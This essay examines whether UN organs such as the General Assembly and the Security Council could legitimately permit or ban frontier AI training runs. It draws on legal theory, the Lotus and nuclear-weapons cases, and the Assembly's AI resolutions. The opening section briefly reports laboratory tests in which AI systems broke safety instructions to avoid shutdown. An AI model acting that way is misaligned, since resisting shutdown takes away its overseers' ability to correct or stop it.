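# Whether United Nations bodies could legitimately authorize or forbid frontier AI risk

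## The decision about AI risk and the UN organs that might take it

Frontier AI risk is the chance that the few most capable AI models at any given time cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, to people who had no part in building them. Private companies build nearly all of these models, mostly in the United States and China. The companies decide how much risk to run, within whatever limits the laws of a few states set, but the people who would bear the harm live all over the world.

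Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, so it is the natural place to look for a body that could permit or ban frontier AI risk on everyone's behalf. Whether any UN body has the standing to do that is both a legal and a moral question, and the two answers can differ.

### The risk and who decides about it now

On 23 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. One of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, said that poorly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, named three threats at the same meeting: people could misuse AI to catastrophic effect, for instance to make a biological weapon;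 a small group could use it to gain power over everyone else; or developers could lose control of a system that acts against their instructions.

Nobody knows how large the risk is. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio says that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. There is some direct evidence of risk, but it is narrower. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, reports laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and finds that developers have no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

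The question of who may decide arises even if the estimated risk is low. If a company exposed everyone alive to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the expected toll would be about eight million people, and it would be odd to treat that as the company's private business.

At present, decisions about frontier AI risk rest largely with the companies developing the models. Developers create a frontier model through a training run, a long computation on thousands of specialised chips in which the model learns from data. They must decide whether to start the run, which safeguards to build in, what test results would be bad enough to hold the model back, and who gets to use it. The Panel finds that many of these decisions "sit inside private firms". Some developers withhold models that exceed a risk threshold, but they define the threshold themselves, and there is no standard evaluation or outside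 verification. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts still mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

In spring 2026, for example, new models found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software within a few weeks of testing, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strong security. An attacker could use such a model as easily as a defender. The developers gave only a select group of organisations access to the models. That may well have been prudent, but it meant that the developers made a decision about everyone's security.

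### How few places build frontier AI

The Panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 gives figures for how concentrated this activity is. They cover 2025.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The first row covers only known clusters, so it would miss any secret ones, and it records where the machines are, not who owns or rents them. The second row probably understates the concentration at the frontier, since "notable" includes many models far less capable than the leading ones. The Panel finds that companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. Private firms produced 91 percent of the notable models.

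A few places outside these two countries have some control over the supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures those chips. A single provider holds 80 percent or more of the world market for each of these two steps and for the design of AI chips, where the American firm NVIDIA leads.

Most governments have no comparable leverage, and many lack the staff to judge what the companies tell them. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. That count predates the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in July 2026 that was open to all governments. However, attending such a meeting does not give a country the means to inspect a model.

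### Who could permit or ban it for everyone

Suppose a company in California plans a training run that its own researchers believe could cause a global disaster. Who could permit or ban it on everyone's behalf?

An AI company has no obvious authority to approve a training run that puts the public at risk. Its directors answer to shareholders, and the people at risk never gave them any say over their lives. The United States government has a better claim, since it has laws, courts and voters behind it and could stop the run. If it allowed the run, the company's position under American law would be settled. It is much harder to see how that permission could make the risk legitimate for someone in Nairobi or Dhaka, who has no vote in American elections and would die in the same accident.

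A ban by a single government has a different problem because it applies only within that country's borders. A rival company elsewhere can carry out a similar run, leaving everyone about as exposed as before. Bengio told the Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same meeting that labs "in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, and that democratic processes and accountable governments have to shape them, as Reuters reports. He added that this would take international cooperation. The hard part is determining which international body would decide, and by what right.

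### The organs of the United Nations

The UN's founding treaty, the United Nations Charter of 1945, sets up six principal organs. The three that matter most for AI risk are the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Secretariat, which the Secretary-General heads. The others are the Economic and Social Council, the Trusteeship Council for former colonial territories, and the International Court of Justice, which rules on disputes between states and gives UN bodies legal opinions on request.

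Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. Important questions need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's very broad scope, but it can mostly only make recommendations to states. It can make binding decisions on the UN's internal affairs, such as the budget.

The Security Council has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. The Council deals with international peace and security, a narrower field than the Assembly's, but within it the Council can make decisions as well as recommendations. All member states have agreed in the Charter "to accept and carry out" those decisions.

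Take one sentence, "No state shall allow a training run above a certain size", and put it through both organs. If the Assembly adopts it by 192 votes to one, every state has received very strong advice, and the one that voted against can carry on without breaking any duty under the Charter. If the Council validly adopts the same sentence as a decision with nine votes in favour and no veto, every member state has to comply, including the great majority that had no seat in the room. (Whether AI risk falls within "peace and security" at all is a further matter, and a contested one.)

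The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer. The Assembly appoints him on the Council's recommendation. He can't forbid anything, but he can bring to the Council any matter that he thinks may threaten peace. He can also argue in public, as António Guterres often has. In November 2026 Guterres urged the Council to work towards common baselines for frontier AI systems and common ways to evaluate their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

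Both the Assembly and the Council can also set up subsidiary bodies. The Assembly created the Scientific Panel in 2025 and launched the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting on non-military AI. The Panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue lets governments and others talk, but neither can give a state an order.

### Why the UN can reach a company only through a state

The UN Charter binds states, so companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not UN members, have no obligation to obey the UN. When the Security Council makes a binding decision, the Charter makes member states responsible for carrying it out, directly and through the international agencies to which they belong.

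A Council ban on a dangerous training run would therefore reach a company through the state where it operates. The Council would require states to prevent such runs. That state would implement the requirement through new or existing law, its regulators would order the company to comply, and its courts would enforce the order. If the state refused, the company would have received no order. The Council could respond with sanctions against the state, and in principle with force, but those measures would also depend on other states to carry them out, and any permanent member could veto them.

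This is a practical difficulty as well as a formal one. On the Panel's figures, about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in two countries, both of which hold a veto. Guterres told the Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI, and Xinhua reports that he cited aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as industries whose makers society already holds to account. In those industries, too, national authorities do most of the licensing of aircraft, drugs and reactors. International bodies work through governments to set standards and inspect.

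### Legal competence, legitimacy and acceptance

Whether a UN body has the legal power to permit or ban frontier AI risk is a separate question from whether it would have any right to do so, though the two are easily confused.

Legal competence is a body's power under its founding treaty to take a certain kind of decision. Lawyers determine it from the treaty's text and from how states have applied the treaty. States can expand competence by amending the Charter or writing a new treaty, but a Charter amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it.

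Legitimacy is the moral right of a body to decide for others. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call this the normative sense. An institution is legitimate in this sense if it has the right to rule, which means making rules and trying to secure compliance by attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to keeping them. In the sociological sense, an institution is legitimate if many people believe it has this right. They illustrate the difference with the World Trade Organization, since people who argue over whether it is legitimate are not usually arguing about how many people believe it has the right to rule.

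Public acceptance of a decision and the right to make it could also differ over AI. If the Council banned large training runs, every state obeyed, and nine people in ten approved, that would establish that people accept the ban. But if most of them approved because they believed it covered all companies equally, when in fact it exempted the laboratories of one permanent member, the Council's right to impose it would look much weaker, even though acceptance was just as high. Acceptance still matters a great deal in practice, because a ban can't protect people if nobody follows it. Some philosophers also doubt that the two senses of legitimacy can be separated so cleanly. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) discusses, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people under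 it, which takes more than their approval. On that view, too, a poll would not settle whether the Council had the right to impose the ban.

A UN body might have the right to rule on AI risk and still get the answer wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls thought that an institution could be legitimate but unjust.

Competence without much legitimacy is familiar at the UN. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council voted on a draft resolution deploring it. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. The Council treated the result as valid, and it is hard to see what else it could have done under the Charter's voting rule, although the Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement. A great many people thought it plainly wrong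 that the invading state could block the Council's verdict on its own invasion. Five days later, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to deplore the invasion. That vote was about the war, not the veto, but it gives some idea of how far the Council's lawful outcome was from what most governments thought.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the state of knowledge about the climate for governments, which rely on its reports in their negotiations. Its work strongly influenced the temperature goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement, but it cannot make any country cut its emissions. The IPCC describes its reports as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the Scientific Panel on AI uses the same phrase for its own mandate. However much respect the Panel earns, it can tell governments what a training run might do, but someone else will have to permit or ban the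 run.

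## What it means to authorize, forbid or only deliberate about a risk

A UN body can let a dangerous training run go ahead by approving it or by doing nothing. The run is equally dangerous either way, but only approval would give the company a justification to offer the people it endangers.

A UN body can do four different things about a risky act:

- It authorizes the act if it makes it permissible, by a valid decision, when the act would otherwise break a prohibition or wrong someone.
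- It forbids the act if it places others under a duty not to do it.
- It tolerates the act if it leaves it unregulated, without deciding for or against it.
- It deliberates about the act if its members exchange evidence and arguments without deciding anything.

A body can combine these over time, for instance by deliberating for a year and then forbidding.

### Liberties and powers

Someone who says that a company has "a right" to train a model might mean that no rule forbids the company from doing so, or that other people must not interfere. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished these two meanings in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913).

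In Hohfeld's scheme, a claim always comes with someone else's duty. If X has a claim that Y stay off his land, Y has a duty to X to stay off. A liberty, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is the absence of a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives the example of a shell on a beach, which you are at liberty to pick up because you have no duty to leave it there.

A power is the ability to change somebody's claims, duties or liberties. A ship's captain uses a power when he orders a sailor to scrub the deck, since the sailor now has a duty to do it. A homeowner who invites a neighbour in also uses a power, since she waives her claim that he stay out and gives him a liberty to enter. People also have immunities, which are protections against other people's powers. For example, nobody else can waive your claim over your computer.

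A company can therefore have a liberty to train a model without anyone having granted it, perhaps because nobody ever made a rule about it. Authorizing and forbidding, however, always require a power.

These relations hold between particular parties. In one of Hohfeld's examples, a man who owns a salad has contracted with Y never to eat it. He owes Y a duty not to eat it, but he is still at liberty to eat it as far as everyone else is concerned. Permission for a training run works the same way, so American approval could leave the company's duties to someone in Dhaka unchanged.

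Hohfeld was writing about law, but the account that the philosopher Joseph Raz (2019) gives in *Normative Powers (revised)* also covers morality. A normative power is the ability to change a normative condition, meaning what someone must or may do. Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, reports that Raz holds that this change comes about "normatively" and not "causally". A UN report that frightened investors into abandoning the training run would stop it causally. By contrast, if the Security Council validly banned such runs, the United States would have a duty to prevent this one, whether or not it did so.

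Raz's best-known use of the idea of normative powers is to explain promises, which he argues bind because the promisor has used such a power. Liam Murphy (2025), who defends a rival view that goes back to David Hume, concedes that Raz's view has perhaps become the prevalent one. Raz also looks for the values that explain and justify a power's existence. So a UN body that claims a power over AI risk owes people an explanation of what good comes from its having that power, and citing a treaty clause won't be enough.

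### What an authorization needs

An authorization has little legal effect unless it lifts a ban. When the Security Council authorizes force, it lifts the Charter's ban on states using force against one another. No treaty forbids large training runs, so a UN permission to carry one out would change very little in international law.

People plausibly have a moral claim that others not expose them to a serious chance of death without their agreement or a very good reason. To authorize the run in the full sense, a UN body would have to remove that claim. But people normally have an immunity against this, meaning that only the person who holds a claim can waive it, unless they have given someone else the power to do so, as people do when they appoint an agent to sell a house. Whether governments at the UN hold any such power for their people is a large and separate question. A body could easily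 have the legal power to lift a treaty ban but lack the moral power to waive anybody's claim against being killed.

The decision must also be specific. To authorize the run, a body would have to specify who may train what, with which safeguards, at what level of risk and until when. A resolution that welcomes the benefits of AI doesn't give anyone permission to do anything specific.

Even a valid authorization would lift a duty from a company without placing one on its suppliers. Hohfeld imagines the owners of a salad telling X that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't promise not to interfere. X wrongs nobody by eating the salad, but he has no complaint if one of the owners holds on to the dish. Likewise, if a company had a UN permit, the Netherlands or Taiwan might still refuse to supply it with chips or the machines to make them.

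### A run with a 3 percent chance of killing everyone

Suppose that the Californian company's run has an estimated 3 percent chance of killing everyone, and that all sides accept this estimate, which in real life they certainly wouldn't. There are about 8.2 billion people, so the expected toll is 0.03 × 8.2 billion, or about 246 million deaths. This is an average, because the run would kill either everyone or nobody.

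| What the UN body does | The company's position | The position of people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates: takes no decision | It answers only to whatever law already applies | They keep any claim they had against the run |
| Deliberates: hears the evidence for the 3 percent figure and publishes it | Its duties are the same, but it can't plead ignorance | They keep their claims and know more |
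| Forbids: decides that no state may allow the run | The United States must stop it, if the decision is binding | They keep their claims and gain protection if the United States complies |
| Authorizes: decides that the run may go ahead on stated conditions | It loses any duty that the body has the power to lift | They lose their claim against the run, if the body had the power to waive it |

Deliberation may do more good here than the table suggests. Engineers might quit after reading the evidence, or voters might demand a national ban. These causal effects could well be larger than those of a ban that nobody obeyed.

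Real bans tend to have thresholds, so people can easily mistake a ban on risks above the threshold for permission to take risks below it. Suppose a UN body forbids every training run with more than a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and a company plans one with a 0.9 percent chance. The expected number of deaths is still about 74 million. The body has not authorized this run, because it has not made a decision about it or waived anyone's claim. But the company would surely advertise the run as compliant with UN rules, and most people would take that as approval. To avoid this, the body would have to state in the ban that falling below the threshold does not count as approval.

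A licensing system authorizes risk, because the body forbids all runs above a certain size and then lifts the ban for particular ones. Each licence therefore needs everything an authorization needs, including any power over other people's claims that this requires. This makes licensing more ambitious than a ban for the body that issues the licences, although it is milder for the companies.

### Whether silence permits

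Discussion of whether the international community has permitted an AI training run if no UN body says anything about it usually starts with the 1927 Lotus judgment, which concerned a collision at sea.

On 2 August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, Lieutenant Demons. France objected that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law giving its courts jurisdiction. Turkey answered that it could prosecute unless a rule prohibited it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. The judges reasoned that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will, so "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

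Under what lawyers call the Lotus principle, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. This is a default rule that applies when nobody has made a decision. It would leave the United States free to allow the 3 percent run until it accepted a rule forbidding the run.

That is a broad conclusion to draw from a judgment about criminal jurisdiction, and the next paragraph of the judgment applies the opposite default. There the Court held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. An accident in a Californian data centre isn't an exercise of American state power in Bangladesh in that sense, so the passage doesn't forbid the run. But it does show that even for the *Lotus* judges, the default depended on where a state exercised its power. Loder, one of the dissenting judges, took a similar idea further. He argued that the independence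 of states itself limits each of them, since a state that punishes foreigners for what they did in foreign territory infringes the sovereign rights of another.

The principle came up in a much harder case in 1996, after the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever permitted. The court found no specific authorization of these weapons and no comprehensive ban on them as such (International Court of Justice, 1996). It concluded that using them would generally break the law of armed conflict, but could not say whether this held when a state's survival was at stake.

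Under the *Lotus* principle, states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, so someone who accepts it could read that gap as permission. The Court's president, whose casting vote had carried the passage, rejected this reading in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (Bedjaoui, 1996). He wrote that the *Lotus* judges had found no prohibition and so inferred permission, but that his own Court had declared neither, and states should not take that as permission to do as they pleased.

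In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, Shahabuddeen (1996) argued for reversing the default, at least in a case of this kind, so that a state acts unlawfully unless international law authorizes what it does. He wrote that "the mere absence of prohibition is not enough." He reminded his colleagues at the International Court of Justice that *Lotus* was about a collision at sea, and that its judges, who spoke of "co-existing independent communities," had never imagined that one state might be able to wipe out all the others. In his view, no state could have a right to do that, because it would destroy the community of states in which rights exist. He thought the risk of annihilation was enough, without annihilation being certain, or even likely, in each case.

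This argument fits the 3 percent run well, but it comes from a dissent and concerns weapons that states use on purpose, whereas a training run is a private project that might go wrong. Shahabuddeen also relied on a long record of treaties and resolutions in which states had described nuclear weapons as a threat to human survival. He would not extend the argument to biological or chemical weapons just because they might be equally deadly; he wanted evidence that the international community saw them the same way. A few alarming statements from AI executives would fall well short of that standard.

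The dispute arose again in 2010, when the International Court of Justice considered Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia. The Court asked only whether any rule prohibited the declaration, and found none. *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010) called this approach an "old, tired view of international law". Simma argued that an act the law doesn't prohibit may be tolerated, permissible or even desirable, and that "tolerated" means only "not illegal". *Declaration of Vice-President Tomka* (2010) denied that the Security Council's silence on Kosovo amounted to tacit approval.

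I think Simma and Tomka have the stronger argument, even if one accepts the Lotus principle, because the principle is about liberties and authorizing is the use of a power. Chang argues in *Do We Have Normative Powers* that people can exercise such a power without communicating anything. But even on her account they have to will something, and a body that has taken no decision hasn't willed that the training run go ahead. A company that trains its model while the UN is silent can truthfully say that no UN body forbade it, but not that the world agreed to it.

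Which default applies matters all the more where one state can veto any decision to change it.

### The argument that a ban needs less authority

Forbidding and authorizing both take a power, but they act on different people. A ban takes a liberty away from the company, while an authorization takes a claim away from everyone the company endangers. This suggests that a body might have enough authority to ban the 3 percent run without having enough to approve it. The argument goes like this:

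1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death wrongs them unless they permit it or there is a strong justification for it.
2. A body that authorizes the run approves exactly that kind of exposure. So it needs the power to give permission for everyone at risk, or the standing to decide for them that the justification is strong enough.
3. A body that bans the run exposes no one to death.
4. So a ban needs only ordinary regulatory standing, the kind that lets an agency stop a factory from poisoning a river.

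The first premise looks solid at 3 percent, because a 3 percent chance of death for every person alive is very different from the risks people ordinarily impose on strangers without asking. Drivers don't need consent from each pedestrian they pass, for example, but the risk to each pedestrian is tiny, and most pedestrians get to drive too.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. Even if a ban exposes no one, it might need special authority for some other reason, and a UN body does not automatically have "ordinary regulatory standing". The agency that protects the river has a legislature behind it and courts that can overrule it. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes a test of Raz's that a UN body could try to meet instead, which is that an authority is legitimate if its directives help people to act better on the reasons that apply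 to them. AI companies have a very strong reason to avoid killing everyone, but rivals and investors make it hard for them to slow down, so an outside body might well help them act on that reason. But Raz also requires that people be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition, but if it is right, it will be hard to meet while experts disagree so much about the size of the risk.

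### What a ban can cost

The third premise is the weakest. A ban can leave people to die of diseases that the model would have helped cure, and it can keep poor countries poor for longer. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If the model would cut that by a tenth, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, and a ban would have to last 41 years to match the run's expected toll of 246 million. If the model would halve deaths, about eight years would be enough. These numbers are invented, and they leave out everyone who would never be born after an extinction, but they show that a long ban could be deadly if the benefits were large enough.

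Defenders of the argument can reply that missing out on a cure is different from being put in danger. Sick people may have a claim to help, but it is doubtful that this claim covers help that puts everyone else at a 3 percent risk of death. The police may stop an ambulance from speeding through a crowded market, even though the patient might die. A cure can also still arrive after a delay, whereas extinction is permanent.

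The reply is much weaker for small risks. If the street is almost empty, stopping the ambulance is outrageous. At a 0.01 percent chance of killing everyone, the run's expected toll is 820,000 deaths, and a model that cut deaths worldwide by a tenth would save that many lives in about seven weeks. A body might still have the standing to ban such a run, but it would need a very good justification.

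The third premise is false if a ban relies on air strikes against data centres in a nuclear-armed country, because these would put lives at risk in a way that inspections and fines do not. One reply is that a body can forbid the run without approving an attack, which would need its own authorization. That seems right, but people who live near the data centre could then demand the same permission or justification for an attack that the company owed everyone else for the run. A body with only ordinary regulatory standing would therefore be limited to peaceful enforcement.

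A ban might also favour whoever breaks it. Suppose the Californian company obeys, but a less careful rival might then carry out a similar run with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If the rival is more than 30 percent likely to do this, the ban increases the overall danger, because 30 percent of 10 percent equals the 3 percent risk from the Californian company's run. If the likelihood is 50 percent, the expected number of deaths rises from 246 million to 410 million.

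The rival would be to blame for those deaths, but that doesn't fully answer the objection, because a body that could see the danger coming would share some of the responsibility. A better answer is that every company can make this argument about every other. If each may go ahead because its rivals are reckless, nobody ever has to stop, and the people at risk face several runs instead of one. The objection is a reason to make a ban cover all the serious contenders and include some way of catching cheats. Where that is impossible, a ban on careful companies alone may be worse than no ban.

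The remaining, narrower argument is that a UN body needs less authority to forbid the 3 percent run than to authorize it, provided the ban also binds rivals, is enforced peacefully and can be lifted when the evidence changes. A mistaken ban would delay benefits, and some people would die waiting for them, which is a serious loss, but people would keep their claim against being put at risk. If the body mistakenly authorizes the run, it will have given up that claim for everyone, and there may be nobody left to hold it to account.

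## What General Assembly resolutions on AI can and cannot do

The General Assembly has adopted several resolutions on AI since March 2024. None of them requires any state to stop a dangerous training run or permits a company to carry one out. This is partly because the Charter gives the Assembly little power to do either, and partly because governments chose to write about other things.

### The Assembly's powers under the Charter

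The Assembly's power to discuss and recommend comes from Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter. Article 10 is the broadest and lets it address recommendations to member states, the Security Council or both. Article 14 lets it recommend peaceful measures for any situation likely to "impair the general welfare", whatever the cause. On an ordinary reading, those words cover frontier AI risk, so the Assembly need not settle whether AI is a matter of peace and security.

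The other articles mostly divide work between the Assembly and the Security Council. Under Article 11 the Assembly may recommend principles for disarmament, but it must refer any question on which "action is necessary" to the Council. The International Court of Justice read "action" in 1962 as coercive action, so the Assembly can still do a good deal without referring a question to the Council. Under Article 12 the Assembly may not make a recommendation on a dispute the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks for one, though in practice the two organs often work on the same crisis. Article 13 requires the Assembly to start studies and encourage the development of international law, and many treaties begin this way.

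General Assembly recommendations don't bind member states, even those that voted for them. The Assembly's decisions do bind on the UN's own affairs, such as dividing the budget costs among members, creating subsidiary bodies and instructing the Secretary-General. It could therefore set up an AI inspectorate, hire the staff and charge every member for it, including the United States and China, but it couldn't make a Californian AI company let the inspectors in.

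Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority on important questions, which include the budget and recommendations on peace and security. Other questions need only a simple majority. Abstentions don't count as votes under the Assembly's rules, so a resolution on AI and development can pass with the support of far fewer than half the members. A recommendation to halt large training runs as a threat to peace would need at least two votes in favour for every one against. Even Uniting for Peace, a 1950 procedure for crises in which a veto blocks the Security Council, gives the Assembly only the power to recommend.

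### How a recommendation can become evidence of law

Recommendations can still affect the law indirectly. Some rules of international law, known as custom, bind states without any treaty because states generally follow a practice believing that the law requires it. A government's vote in the Assembly is some evidence of that belief, which lawyers call *opinio juris*.

The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that General Assembly resolutions "may sometimes have normative value" even if they are not binding. Whether a particular resolution does depends on its content, the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it, and whether states took it to express a legal rule. A series of resolutions can also show a rule emerging gradually.

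The content of the nuclear resolutions supported a legal ban. In 1961 the Assembly declared that using nuclear weapons would violate the Charter and be a crime against mankind, and it later recalled that declaration year after year. But the 1961 vote was 55 to 20 with 26 abstentions, several later resolutions also met substantial opposition, and the nuclear powers kept relying on deterrence. The Court took the resolutions as a sign of deep concern but held that they did not show that states believed using nuclear weapons was illegal.

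An Assembly resolution against dangerous training runs would struggle to become customary international law if the United States or China voted against it. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice said that the practice behind a new rule of custom should include that of "States whose interests are specially affected". The United States and China surely qualify, since they have nearly all the frontier developers. Bangladesh seems specially affected too, because its people would die in an accident, but it can't supply the missing practice because it has no frontier laboratories to restrain. Even if a custom did form, a state that had persistently objected while it was forming would usually not be bound by it.

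### The four texts of 2024

The UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI was *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 2024). The United States led it, and more than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China followed in July with *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311, 2024), which had over 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

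In September the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1), with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. In December it adopted resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain.

| Text | Who led it | Vote | Scope | Strongest verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, 21 March 2024 | United States | Adopted without a vote | Non-military AI, for sustainable development | "Calls upon" states to stop using certain systems |
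| 78/311, 1 July 2024 | China | Adopted without a vote | Help for developing countries to build and use AI | "Resolves" to bridge AI divides |
| Global Digital Compact, in 79/1, 22 September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia chaired the talks | Adopted without a vote | Digital cooperation, with AI as one of five objectives | "Commit" to create a scientific panel and a dialogue |
| 79/239, 24 December 2024 | Netherlands and South Korea | 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions | Military AI | "Affirms" that international law applies |

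The Chinese text is mainly about sharing AI more widely. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) describes provisions on sharing knowledge, funding and practical assistance for developing countries. The American Society of International Law adds that the resolution encourages lower barriers to technology and a fair business environment, and that it excludes military uses. China had its own reasons to want lower barriers, since American export controls were keeping the most advanced AI chips from its companies. The aim of wider access also conflicts with restraint, because a government that wants more access to AI may well see a limit on large training runs as another barrier.

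Governments worded the Compact as a set of commitments, but the Assembly could carry out the main ones on AI by itself. It did so in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, which established the Panel and the Dialogue, according to a UN press release.

Adoption without a vote means that no state insisted on one, not that every state agreed. On the morning the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, Russia tried to amend it to say that the UN must not intervene in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, then adopted the Pact without a vote.

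### Whether 78/265 prohibits anything

Paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), comes closest of these texts to a ban. It calls on states, and where applicable on others, to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that nobody could run without breaking human rights law, or that create "undue risks" to people's human rights.

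A model with a 3 percent chance of killing everyone would seem to easily qualify as an undue risk to human rights. Life is a human right, and people must be alive to enjoy the others.

The paragraph still isn't a prohibition, because "calls upon" is the language of a recommendation and nobody has the job of deciding which risks are undue. It also covers only the *use* of AI systems. Elsewhere the resolution lists design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment and use as separate stages, so the drafters could have included training runs here but did not. This matters because developers might lose control of a model during training or internal tests, before they release it.

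Even if the paragraph only restates duties that states already have under human rights treaties, those duties help the person in Dhaka less than they seem to. A government that has ratified such a treaty must protect the right to life whatever the Assembly recommends. But the United States, which has ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, maintains that its duties under the treaty stop at its own borders. China has signed that treaty without ratifying it.

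The paragraph does not permit companies to take every risk that isn't "undue". The resolution encourages investment in AI and promotes the "design, development, deployment and use" of safe, secure and trustworthy systems, but this encouragement is too general to authorize a particular training run. It also covers only AI that meets the Assembly's description, which includes being reliable and explainable. The Scientific Panel found that developers have no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, so a frontier company would struggle to show that its riskiest model fits that description.

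### The risks the texts leave out

UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 lists discrimination, invasions of privacy, damage to the integrity of information and wider gaps between countries as risks of AI. It does not mention extinction or loss of control, and its closest reference to catastrophe is a greater potential for "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

The American ambassador used stronger language when she introduced the draft, telling the Assembly that "artificial intelligence poses existential, universal challenges", according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. Her next sentence was about deepfakes and elections, so she may not have meant human extinction. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* also quotes her as saying that the world must "govern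 this technology rather than have it govern us". Her speech was not part of the text that the co-sponsors endorsed.

The other three texts don't fill the gap. Resolution 78/311 is about access to AI. The Pact for the Future opens with a warning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but the warning is about the world in general, and the AI part of the Compact doesn't repeat the phrase. The military resolution concerns dangers such as arms races and escalation, which could end in catastrophe, but through governments using AI in war rather than a company losing control of a model.

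One part of 78/265, paragraph 6, does resemble frontier safety work. It encourages states to promote testing and risk mitigation while developers are building a system and before they deploy it. It adds that such measures should promote innovation, and that states should act "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. A government that already wants to test frontier models could cite this paragraph in support, but an unwilling government could cite its national priorities as a reason not to test.

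The choice of forum may explain part of the silence. The Assembly adopted both 78/265 and 78/311 under an agenda item on economic and social development, where delegates see AI mainly as something poor countries lack. They weren't considering whether anyone should be allowed to train a model that might kill everyone, so their silence on that question doesn't amount to approval. Judge Tomka took the same view of the Security Council's silence on Kosovo.

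Under the Court's 1996 test, resolution 78/265 has nearly the opposite weakness to the nuclear resolutions. The Assembly adopted it with wide sponsorship and no vote against it, but it contains no rule about training runs that states could have accepted as law.

### The vote of November 2026

The agreement of 2024 had weakened by autumn 2026. On 24 November, the Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) takes the date from Russia's mission to the UN.

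Reports differ on the number of abstentions. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from a Russian legal news agency, gives 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives 47. It also gives 47 for a separate vote on trade, so one figure may have been mistakenly used for both. But 47 would bring the total, including abstentions, to 183, very close to the totals for the trade text and another text the committee approved. The outcome is the same either way, since abstentions don't count toward the result.

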